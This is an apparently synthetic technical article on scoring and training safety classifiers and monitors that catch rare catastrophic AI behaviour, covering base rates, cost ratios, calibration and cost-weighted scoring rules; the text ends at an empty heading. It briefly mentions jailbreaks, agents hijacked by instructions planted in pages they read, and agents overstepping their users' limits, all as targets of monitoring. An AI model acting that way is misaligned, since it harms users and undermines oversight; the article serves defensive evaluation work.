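# Scoring and training classifiers meant to catch rare catastrophic AI behaviors

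## Why rare catastrophes defeat ordinary accuracy measures

A safety classifier is a model that scores how likely each exchange with an AI system, or each action the system takes, is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and any case that scores above it triggers a response. A classifier that blocks these cases is a *filter*, and one that only flags them for a person or another program to review is a *monitor*. Some safety classifiers are full language models working from a written prompt. Others are probes, small networks that read the internal activations of the model they watch. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that detect requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a prompted language model does, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

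One of the two targets of these classifiers is the user who wants help with something catastrophic, such as a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to check every request to its Fable series, and most of the queries they block can go to a less capable model instead, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many harmless users to run into the filter, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

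The other target is the AI system itself. An agent (a language model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) may do something dangerous because an attacker planted instructions in a page it read, or because it goes beyond its users' limits in pursuing its task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which describes preparations for releasing its Astra model, covers protections against cyber abuse and unauthorized actions together.

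Events of both kinds are rare. OpenAI estimates in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns with one of its models would violate the company's harassment policy. Harassment is a common harm, and serious attempts at mass murder are presumably orders of magnitude rarer. OpenAI also warns that the automatic labels behind such estimates may be imprecise for rare behaviors.

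### Misses, false alarms and their rates

A classifier errs when it fails to flag a harmful case (a *miss*, or false negative) or flags a harmless one (a *false alarm*, or false positive). *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Each is calculated from only one class of case, so neither changes merely because harmful cases become rarer.

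*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and *accuracy* is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right. Both measures combine harmful and harmless cases, so they depend on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and the pair of values at a chosen threshold is the classifier's *operating point*. A similar trade-off appears across classifiers. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu et al., 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of AI misbehavior and found that, among most of them, those with fewer misses had more false alarms.

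### Ten catastrophes in ten million exchanges

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 10 are catastrophic, a base rate of one in a million. It can use filter A, which has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, or filter B, which has 80% recall and a 0.01% false-positive rate. Error rates this low are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a filter that guards Claude. These are the daily averages for both filters, with two crude policies for comparison:

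| Policy | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 9.5 | 0.5 | about 10,000 | 0.095% | 99.90% |
| Filter B | 8 | 2 | about 1,000 | 0.79% | 99.99% |
| Never flag | 0 | 10 | 0 | none | 99.9999% |
| Block everything | 10 | 0 | about 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

When there are a million harmless exchanges for each harmful one, a policy that never flags anything is 99.9999% accurate but misses every catastrophe. Filter A catches nearly all of them, yet it has the lowest accuracy of the three policies that leave the service running. At this ratio, accuracy is almost equal to one minus the false-positive rate, and recall barely affects it.

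Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Finley had forecast a tornado 100 times and been right 28 times, and he had missed 23 of the 51 occasions when one occurred.

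Test designers can avoid this absurdity by using equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, as Yang and colleagues did when they paired each of their 1,505 samples of misbehavior with a benign one. On such a set, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of benign cases left unflagged, so filter A would score about 97.5%, filter B 90% and "never flag" 50%. These scores look more sensible, but they barely reflect false alarms. The tenfold difference between the two filters' false-positive rates changes accuracy by less than 0.05 percentage points, although on live traffic it means 9,000 more wrongly blocked exchanges a day.

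Higher overall accuracy does not guarantee better performance at the strict thresholds at which a filter has to run. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared classifiers that reason in text before giving a verdict with classifiers that answer at once. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but for one fine-tuned safety classifier, it reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%.

### What a flag is worth

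Of the roughly 10,010 exchanges that filter A flags in a day, 9.5 are catastrophic, or about one in 1,054. Write *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, and precision is

*br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is tiny, precision is roughly *b* times *r*/*f*. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so raising filter B's recall from 80% to 100% would improve its precision by a quarter at most. Cutting the false alarm rate *f* by a factor of ten improves precision tenfold, and further cuts have no such ceiling. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false alarm rate limits the performance of systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The fallacy in the title is judging how far to trust an alarm by the detector's good error rates, while forgetting how rarely the event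 it detects happens.

Published results for AI monitors mostly assume base rates far higher than one in a million. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that misbehave, found that its best detector had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-positive rate. In its test set 8.1% of cases were bad, and at that rate 60% of alerts are real. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the worked example would have about 58,700 false alerts for every real one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict harmful behavior before it happens, assumed a base rate of 8% and set targets of at least 75% recall and at least 70% precision. None of the models it evaluated met both.

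The AUROC, a popular summary measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It ignores the base rate, so a detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts when harmful cases are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At a threshold aimed at 80% recall, the detector gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. When attacks made up 0.1% of cases, its calculated precision (the share of alerts that are true) was 0.4%.

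The false-positive rate depends on which harmless cases the classifier receives. When Kramár and colleagues prompted the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to act as a classifier, it flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions that look like attacks. Filter A's 0.1% is an average over a particular mix of traffic, and the same filter would have a higher false-positive rate on a service with more security engineers among its users.

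### Putting a price on a miss

Accuracy gives every error the same weight, so it counts a missed catastrophe and a false alarm as equally bad, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025). They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the three, more than half of the papers that evaluated a binary classifier reported accuracy.

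The obvious repair is to state the *cost ratio*, R: the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard rule for decisions with unequal costs, which is to take whichever action has the lower expected cost. Suppose an exchange has probability *p* of being harmful, and count costs in false alarms. Flagging it costs 1 if it is harmless, so the expected cost of flagging is 1 − *p*. Letting it through costs R if it is harmful, so the expected cost of letting it through is *p*R. Flagging is the cheaper act when

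1 − *p* < *p*R, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + R).

The *cost threshold* is 1/(1 + R). With equal costs, it is one half. At R = 1,000 it is about 0.1%, and at R = 100,000 it is about 0.001%. A filter that blocks exchanges whenever the estimated probability of harm exceeds this threshold will correctly block many that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

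Elkan shows that one number is enough even when catching a real attack has its own cost, such as staff time. Any sensible table of the four costs (a hit, a miss, a false alarm, and a harmless case let through) leads to the same decisions as a table with one free number. R must then be the extra cost of missing a harmful case instead of catching it, divided by the extra cost of flagging a harmless case instead of letting it pass.

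The daily bill for the four policies, in units of one false alarm, is then:

| Policy | Daily cost | At R = 1,000 | At R = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10,000 + 0.5R | 10,500 | 60,000 |
| Filter B | 1,000 + 2R | 3,000 | 201,000 |
| No filter | 10R | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Block everything | about 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

At R = 1,000, filter B is the best choice by a wide margin, and filter A is worse than no filter at all, despite its 95% recall. At R = 100,000, filter A's total loss is less than a third of B's. The two are tied at R = 6,000, where each has a total loss of 13,000. Moving from B to A yields 1.5 more catches a day but adds 9,000 false alarms, or 6,000 per extra catch, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 6,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

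A filter beats no filter exactly when its precision is above the cost threshold. Filter A fails at R = 1,000 because only one in 1,054 of its flags is real, while the threshold is one in 1,001, so blocking a flagged exchange does more harm on average than letting it through. Filter B's precision is above the threshold once R exceeds 125. Blocking everything beats doing nothing only when R passes a million, and it beats filter A only at around 20 million. Finley raised 72 false alarms for 28 catches, so his forecasts were better than none if a missed tornado was worse than about 2.6 false warnings. Murphy notes that the philosopher C. S. Peirce gave a formula for the average profit per forecast in an 1884 reply to Finley.

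R is easy to misread from published numbers. When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their probes, they gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic a weight of 50 and the miss rate a weight of 5. These weights don't mean that a false alarm mattered ten times as much as a miss, because they apply to rates, which are shares of very different totals. In the worked example, one percentage point of false-positive rate is 100,000 false alarms, and one point of miss rate is a tenth of a miss. Weights of 50 and 5 would then make one miss count as much as 100,000 false alarms, so R would be 100,000.

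### Probabilities and the usual losses

The cost threshold applies to a probability, so the classifier's score has to be usable as a probability. A classifier is *calibrated* when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the exchanges it scores at one in 1,000, about one in 1,000 are harmful. Flores and colleagues explain that the best cutoff for a calibrated model is the cost threshold itself.

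Two losses are commonly used to train and grade probabilities. *Log loss*, or cross-entropy, is −log *p* when the case is harmful and −log(1 − *p*) when it is harmless. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between *p* and the truth, with harmful counted as 1 and harmless as 0. Both are *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected loss by reporting its true belief. Both also treat the two outcomes symmetrically, and neither formula includes R. A catastrophe scored at 10% therefore receives the same loss as a harmless exchange scored at 90%, which is 2.30 under log loss (with natural logarithms) and 0.81 under the Brier score.

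The Brier score and log loss treat rare events differently. In the example, one forecaster could assign every exchange a probability of zero, while another assigns the true base rate of one in a million. Over a day, their total Brier scores are nearly identical, at 10 and 9.99999. Under log loss, the second forecaster's total is about 148, but the first's is infinite because ten events occurred that it had given zero probability. Flores and colleagues trace this contrast to how the losses weight decisions at different cost ratios. Log loss gives heavy weight to extreme ratios, while the Brier score weights all ratios evenly. Neither weighting was chosen to match a particular user's R.

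There are four views on where to account for R. The first is to train the classifier with an ordinary loss and apply R only afterward, by flagging whatever scores above 1/(1 + R). The second is to build R into the scoring rule, so that the loss gives the most weight to the probabilities where the most consequential decisions are made. The third is to replace an explicit R with a budget and maximize recall under a fixed cap on false alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) did this when setting thresholds for a filter against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The fourth is to judge a filter by the worst failure a determined attacker can find, because average performance on ordinary traffic is a poor predictor of performance against someone searching for gaps.

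## The case for a standard training loss and a cost-based threshold

The simplest way to account for R is to train the safety classifier with an ordinary loss and then use the cost threshold to decide what to flag. Elkan recommended this procedure in 2001 for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, two standard learning methods of the time. He advised learning from the training data as given, and then using the estimated probabilities to find the decisions with the lowest expected cost.

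### One probability for every price

The expected costs of flagging an exchange and of letting it through depend on its text only through *p*, the probability of harm. Two exchanges with the same *p* therefore call for the same decision at a given R, however different they look. Someone who knew the true probabilities could make the decision with the lowest expected cost at any R, and would gain nothing from a separate model for one particular R.

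An ordinary loss already rewards those probabilities. Suppose the true probability of harm is *q* and the classifier's output is *p*. The expected log loss is

−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*).

The slope of the expected log loss, −*q*/*p* + (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only when the output *p* equals the true probability *q*. Log loss is therefore *strictly proper*, which means that the true probability gives a lower expected loss than any other output. The Brier score is also strictly proper.

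One classifier can then serve operators who weigh misses and false alarms differently. Suppose three services use the same scores. The first sends flagged exchanges to a reviewer, so its false alarms do little harm and it sets R at 100,000. The second hands them to a weaker model and sets R at 10,000, and the third blocks them and sets R at 1,000. Their thresholds are about 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%, respectively. If the second service finds that false alarms annoy users twice as much as it thought, its R falls to 5,000 and its threshold rises to 0.02%, without any retraining.

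Methods that put costs into the training data lack this flexibility. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, give the example of MetaCost, a 1999 algorithm that relabels the training examples according to the costs, so the classifier needs retraining whenever the costs change. True costs are also often unavailable during training, as Komisarenko (2026) notes in *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning*.

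An *omnipredictor* is a model that serves many losses at once. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) defines it relative to a list of losses and a chosen class of models. For every loss on the list, the omnipredictor's outputs, after a fixed conversion that uses no further data, must come within ε of the best result that any model in the class achieves on that loss. The true probabilities meet this standard for every list and every class, but they are usually unavailable. *Omnipredictors* (2021) showed that an algorithm can learn a good substitute for a wide family of losses without knowing in advance which one will apply. Okoroafor and colleagues showed that this need not take much more data than learning for a single loss.

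The margin ε matters a great deal for rare catastrophes, though. If a miss has a cost of 1 and the base rate is one in a million, a filter that never flags anything has an expected cost of one millionth per exchange. Even this useless filter meets a guarantee with ε at one in a thousand, so a meaningful guarantee needs ε well below one in a million. The number of examples needed to learn with a single loss generally grows as 1/ε², which at that level means more than a trillion examples.

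### Weighting and resampling multiply the odds

When only one exchange in a million is harmful, few developers can follow the advice to train on data as given. Most instead use class weighting, which multiplies the loss on harmful examples by a constant *w*, or train on a set with a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic. Either step multiplies the classifier's estimated odds of harm by a known factor.

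With a weight of *w*, the expected log loss becomes −*wq* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), and the output that minimizes it is

*p*<sub>w</sub> = *wq*/(*wq* + 1 − *q*).

This is easier to see in odds, the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. The true odds are *q*/(1 − *q*), and weighting multiplies them by *w*. Dividing by *w* recovers the true probability:

*q* = *p*<sub>w</sub>/(*p*<sub>w</sub> + *w*(1 − *p*<sub>w</sub>)).

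Autor and colleagues use a weight of 99 for pneumonia in chest X-rays. A true probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, which this weight turns into even odds, or 50%:

| True probability | Output when *w* = 99 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0099% |
| 0.1% | 9.0% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 99% |

Weighting does not change the order of the cases. An output above one half means a true probability above 1/(1 + *w*), so a perfect model with *w* = R and a cutoff of one half flags exactly the same exchanges as an unweighted one with the cost threshold. For such a model, weighting only fixes R at training time. It can also lead a developer to count the costs twice. If the developer trains with a weight of 99 and then lowers the cutoff to 1%, the filter behaves as if R were 9,801.

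Changing the mix of examples works the same way. Elkan proved that, to make a cutoff of one half act like the cost threshold, a developer should multiply the number of harmless examples by 1/R. At R = 1,000, that means keeping a random one in 1,000. But Elkan argued that changing the mix was mostly pointless. A Bayesian classifier models the harmful and harmless examples separately, so a new mix changes only its estimate of the base rate. Decision trees choose much the same splits whatever the mix. The exception is pruning, because when one class is rare, standard pruning often cuts a tree down to a single node that always predicts the common class. Elkan therefore advised against pruning trees used to estimate probabilities. This reasoning doesn't cover neural networks, but Autor and colleagues found in tests on images that neural networks also did better with unweighted training and a later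 adjustment.

Forecasters of other rare events already make this correction. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) trained on every heatwave in its data but only a tenth of the other cases. This inflates the predicted odds of a heatwave tenfold, so the paper then corrected the forecasts.

The factor is much larger for a safety classifier trained on a balanced set. If the true base rate is one in a million, training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples multiplies the odds by 999,999. An output of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of one in a million, and the right cutoff is about 99.9% for R = 1,000 and about 91% for R = 100,000. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained a guard model (a language model that classifies prompts and responses as safe or unsafe) on equal numbers of safe and unsafe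 examples. The model compares how likely the text is under each label and by default picks the label that gives the higher likelihood. This is correct if the two classes are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad. At a base rate of one in a million, the same rule suits an operator whose R is about a million. If R is 1,000, the model should flag text only when it is at least about 1,000 times as likely under "unsafe" as under "safe".

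### When the base rate moves

The same arithmetic handles *label shift*, a change in how common harmful exchanges are while the harmful ones, and the harmless ones, look the same as before. Elkan derived the correction from Bayes' rule, and Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, write it as a multiplication of odds. Together with the correction for weighting, it gives

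true odds = output odds × (live base-rate odds ÷ training base-rate odds) ÷ *w*.

Suppose the number of catastrophic exchanges in the worked example doubles from 10 to 20 a day, with no change in their content. Each exchange's odds of being catastrophic then double, so one that was at 0.06% is now at 0.12%, which is above the threshold for R = 1,000. The threshold stays the same because R has not changed.

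If the content changes as well, the formula can fail badly. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studied systems that answer a query only when they are confident enough. When queries outside a system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, the precision of its answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting by the exact new shares restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. Reweighting could not help when the right answers changed but the queries looked the same. At 10% severity, a change of this sort led the system to decline every query, even after it was recalibrated with fresh labels. A new jailbreak can have a similar effect, because it gives harmful requests a form that used to be harmless.

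The correction also cannot supply information that the classifier lacks. *MASH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying the risk of mass shootings, applied it using the true class shares. On one data source, the classifier found none of the highest-risk cases before or after the correction. On a source with more informative features, precision rose from 25% to 37% while recall fell from 34% to 25%.

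### Where a finite model goes wrong

The argument so far assumes that the model can give the right probability for every exchange. A strictly proper loss is lowest on average when the model does so, but a finite model can't, and the choice of loss then affects where its errors fall. One objection to an ordinary loss is that it puts those errors in the wrong places.

If R = 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%. Scoring an exchange at 0.05% when its true probability is 0.2% makes the filter let through an exchange it should block, and adds about 0.0013 to the expected log loss. If the score is 30% and the true probability is 60%, the filter blocks the exchange either way, but the error adds about 0.19, or 150 times as much. Exchanges with tiny probabilities are far more numerous, which offsets some of this difference, but the resulting balance does not depend on R.

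The argument also depends on the probabilities being accurate in a range where few people check them, down to about one in a million when R is a million. Flores and colleagues show that a single R doesn't require full calibration, only that each score and the true probability it corresponds to fall on the same side of the threshold. Using one classifier for many values of R is more demanding, because it must be calibrated across the whole range of their thresholds.

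Published guard models are poorly calibrated even at ordinary probabilities. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 datasets using expected calibration error. This metric groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The lowest average error was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several models made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. On prompts from jailbreak attacks, one model classified well, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 92.8%, but had a calibration error of 34.9%. Lek and colleagues' newer model has an error of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for the competing Qwen3Guard.

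Even a very low calibration error would be weak evidence that a classifier handles rare catastrophes well. If the predicted probabilities are split into ten groups of equal width, an exchange scored at 0.001% and another scored at 5% fall into the same group. On traffic with a base rate of one in a million, a classifier that always outputs zero has a calibration error of only 0.0001%.

### Recalibrating on natural traffic

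Supporters of the standard loss can reply that a developer can correct the probabilities after training. The developer labels a sample of natural traffic, compares the classifier's scores with how often harm occurred, and fits a function that converts scores into estimated probabilities of harm. The developer then applies the cost-based threshold to those estimates.

The simplest correction adds one constant to every score's log odds. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) chose the constant so that the average corrected score matched the share of positive cases in a labeled pilot sample. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve instead, but it can calibrate poorly when developers discarded most of the common class before training. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, conclude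 that it may be appropriate for such a model if it would have calibrated the same model trained on the full data.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower probability. Its usual algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighboring groups until the observed frequencies never decrease. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the result is an omnipredictor among all order-preserving conversions, so the same converted scores can be used for every R. But every exchange that scores below the lowest-scoring harmful case in the sample gets a probability of exactly zero. This is a problem when harm is rare, because no R is large enough to flag those exchanges. A random sample of a million exchanges would contain about one catastrophe, which is very little evidence for fitting any of these curves.

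At milder imbalances, recalibration works well. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested two kinds of tree-based model on five datasets, the most unbalanced of which had 70 common cases for each rare one. On that dataset, discarding common cases until the classes were equal raised the calibration error from 0.8% to 39.5%. Liu attributes this mainly to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of small size from the effect of balancing. By the odds formula, balancing alone would turn the dataset's 1.4% base rate into 50%.

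Liu also tried SMOTE, a method that creates artificial rare cases by blending real ones. Applying the odds formula to the resulting probabilities raised the average calibration error from 9.0% to 9.6%, while isotonic regression cut it to 2.6%. The formula probably failed because artificial cases change what the rare class looks like as well as how common it is. Developers who train on generated examples of attacks should expect the same problem and prefer recalibration on real data to the formula.

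The formula can also overcorrect, because *w* describes the shift in the odds at the minimum of the weighted loss, which a trained model may not reach. On the dataset with the 70-to-1 imbalance, Liu's class-weighted models had a calibration error of 0.9%, barely above the unweighted figure. The weights had evidently moved the outputs very little, so dividing the odds by *w* would have made them far too small.

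A repair can go out of date when the underlying model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model it reads with an updated version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to its target without new labels. This fixes only the false-positive rate, since restoring the probabilities would also require harmful examples. Attackers can also exploit the reset by tampering with the stored prompts. When Shire and Kim made 1% of a stored set of 1,000 prompts harmful, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

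All of these repairs change the scores without changing their order. If a model with limited capacity has used it to distinguish 30% probabilities from 60% ones, and ranks some catastrophic requests below thousands of harmless ones, recalibration will make the scores reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but the catastrophic requests will stay where they are in the queue.

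## The case for building the costs into the scoring rule

A classifier that ranks catastrophic requests badly has to learn a better order, and the loss determines which improvements training rewards. Supporters of cost-aware scoring therefore want to change the loss so that it stays proper but concentrates its penalties on the errors that lead to damaging decisions.

Costs can be built into a strictly proper scoring rule because such rules agree only on which forecaster is perfect. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different rules rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, so the rule has to suit the application.

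### A proper scoring rule is a mixture of decisions

An operator with cost threshold *c* can scale the two costs to add up to one, so that a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. A miss still costs R times as much as a false alarm, because *c* = 1/(1 + R).

Now suppose that many operators use the same classifier, each with their own threshold, and let *w*(*c*) be the weight on operators whose threshold is *c*. This is the *threshold weight function*. A harmful exchange with score *p* gets past every operator whose threshold is *p* or higher. A harmless exchange with the same score is a false alarm for every operator whose threshold is below *p*. The total costs are

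loss if harmful = ∫<sub>*p*</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c*,

loss if harmless = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*p*</sup> *c* *w*(*c*) d*c*.

No operator can do better on average than one who acts on the true probability, so this total is a proper scoring rule for any non-negative weights. Conversely, essentially every proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event has this form, apart from added constants. Shuford, Albert and Massengill showed this for smooth rules in 1966. Savage gave another version in 1971, and Schervish gave the most general one in 1989.

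Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, give a short proof for smooth losses. Write *L*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) for the loss on a harmful exchange and *L*<sub>0</sub>(*p*) for the loss on a harmless one. If the true probability is *q*, the expected loss is *qL*<sub>1</sub>(*p*) + (1 − *q*)*L*<sub>0</sub>(*p*). A proper rule has its minimum at *p* = *q*, so the slope there must be zero:

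*qL*<sub>1</sub>′(*q*) + (1 − *q*)*L*<sub>0</sub>′(*q*) = 0, or −*L*<sub>1</sub>′(*q*)/(1 − *q*) = *L*<sub>0</sub>′(*q*)/*q*.

If we call the common value *w*(*q*), then *L*<sub>1</sub>′(*p*) = −(1 − *p*)*w*(*p*) and *L*<sub>0</sub>′(*p*) = *pw*(*p*), and integrating these gives the two formulas above. The slope of the expected loss at any score *p* is (*p* − *q*)*w*(*p*). If *w* is never negative, the expected loss falls until *p* reaches the true probability *q* and rises afterward. If *w* is also positive almost everywhere, the rule is strictly proper.

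Integrating that slope from *q* to *p* gives the extra expected loss from an inaccurate score, which is the sum of |*q* − *c*|*w*(*c*) over the thresholds *c* between *p* and *q*. The error adds no loss for operators with thresholds outside that gap, because they make the same decision with the inaccurate score as with the true probability.

In *Forecasting Conditional Probabilities of Binary Outcomes under Misspecification*, Elliott, Ghanem and Krüger (2015) interpret *w* as describing the people who use a forecast. In their example, a fisherman stays ashore if the chance of a storm is above 25%, because going out in a storm could be fatal. A restaurant owner cuts staff only if the chance is above 75%, because an unnecessary cut loses business. A scoring rule for storm forecasts has to give some weight to each of them, whether or not its designer considered them.

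### Where familiar losses put their weight

For the Brier score, *w*(*c*) = 2 at every threshold. The integrals are then (1 − *p*)² for a harmful exchange and *p*² for a harmless one, which is the usual formula. For log loss, *w*(*c*) = 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)). The factor 1 − *c* cancels in the first integral and *c* cancels in the second, leaving −log *p* and −log(1 − *p*).

The Brier score weights all decision thresholds equally, which suits rare catastrophes poorly. Thresholds below 0.001, which apply when a miss is more than about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, get 0.1% of the weight. Half the weight goes to thresholds above 0.5, which apply when a false alarm is worse than a miss.

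Log loss weights thresholds evenly on the log-odds scale, so each tenfold step in odds has the same weight, about 2.3. There are 12 such steps between odds of one to a million and a million to one. Two of them cover cost ratios R from 1,000 to 100,000, and six cover cost ratios below one.

Suppose the classifier gives a catastrophic exchange a probability of one in a million. Operators with R between 1,000 and 100,000 account for a third of the resulting log loss of 13.8, but only 0.2% of the Brier score, which is almost exactly 1.

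Both rules are symmetric, but Elliott and colleagues see no general reason to require symmetry. They give an asymmetric alternative with *w*(*c*) = 1/*c*, which keeps log loss's emphasis on small thresholds but drops its emphasis on large ones. The loss is −log *p* + *p* − 1 for a harmful exchange and *p* for a harmless one. A harmful exchange scored at 10% has a loss of 1.40, and a harmless exchange scored at 90% has a loss of 0.90, whereas log loss gives 2.30 for both. The rule is still strictly proper, unlike a loss that multiplies the penalty for misses.

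### Confining the weight to a range

An operator who knows roughly what R is can go further and remove all weight outside the plausible range. If R lies between 1,000 and 100,000, the thresholds run from *a* = 1/100,001 to *b* = 1/1,001, or from about 0.001% to 0.1%. The operator then keeps log loss's weight function between *a* and *b* and sets *w* to zero elsewhere.

This *threshold-weighted* rule is easy to compute. Move any score below *a* up to *a*, and any score above *b* down to *b*. Then take the ordinary log loss and subtract the loss that a perfect forecaster would have after the same clipping. Some examples:

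| Score | Log loss, harmful | Log loss, harmless | Range-only loss, harmful | Range-only loss, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 13.82 | 0.000001 | 4.60 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 9.21 | 0.0001 | 2.30 | 0.00009 |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | 0.0005 | 0.69 | 0.00049 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.00099 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.00099 |

The largest possible loss is about 4,650 times as large for a catastrophe as for a harmless exchange. Scores of 10% and 90% have the same loss, because every operator in the range would flag the exchange at either score.

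This changes which errors matter. Scoring an exchange at 30% when the true probability is 60% is a large error under log loss, but it now adds nothing to the expected loss. Scoring one at 0.05% when the true probability is 0.2% adds about 0.0009.

The rule is proper but not strictly proper, as Flores and colleagues prove for clipped scores in general. A forecaster who believes that the probability is 60% expects the same score from reporting 10% as from reporting 60%. This is harmless when comparing finished classifiers for operators in the range, but it causes trouble in training. Log loss pushes a score's log odds up or down in proportion to *p* − *y*, where *p* is the score and *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The range-only rule gives the same push inside the range and none outside it. If the worst miss in the training set is a catastrophe scored at one in a million,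 its score is below the range, so small changes in that score don't affect the loss and the example has no influence on the next update.

One fix is to clip only at the top and keep log loss's weight on every threshold below *b*. The bad miss then has a loss of 6.9 and a full-strength gradient, and the rule still puts no weight on the difference between 30% and 60%. Adding a small fraction of ordinary log loss would also work and would make the rule strictly proper again.

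### Pipelines with several responses

Many systems can respond to a suspicious exchange in several ways, such as logging it, sending it to a reviewer, rerouting it to a weaker model or blocking it. Each step to a stronger response has its own cost threshold. If a step adds a cost of *f* when the exchange is harmless and averts harm worth *m* when it is catastrophic, it is worth taking when *p*, the probability that the exchange is catastrophic, is above *f*/(*f* + *m*).

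Here is an invented example, with costs in units of the extra cost of wrongly blocking an exchange instead of rerouting it:

| Step | Added cost if harmless | Harm averted if catastrophic | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| Review | 0.05 | 5,000 | 0.001% |
| Reroute | 0.2 | 2,000 | 0.01% |
| Block | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The right scoring rule for this pipeline puts all its weight at the thresholds of the four steps. The weight at each threshold is *f* + *m*, so the review step has five times the weight of the logging step. If a catastrophic exchange scores 0.005%, the system logs it and sends it for review but does not reroute or block it, so the loss is 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000. A harmless exchange with the same score has a loss of 0.051.

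The example assumes that the thresholds rise from one step to the next. If rerouting had a higher threshold than blocking, it would never be the best final response, and the designer could treat the two as one step. The weights also depend on how much harm each response averts, which may be hard to estimate. But a team that has chosen four responses has already made a judgment of this kind, and the scoring rule only makes it explicit.

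Weather services have the same problem with tiered warnings. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) presents scores designed for these warnings at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The user picks a risk parameter, which sets the probability at which a forecaster should issue a warning. With many existing measures, the best threshold changes from one forecast to the next or depends on how common the event is. One version of the score also reduces the penalty for near misses and close false alarms.

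### Spending a limited model's accuracy where it matters

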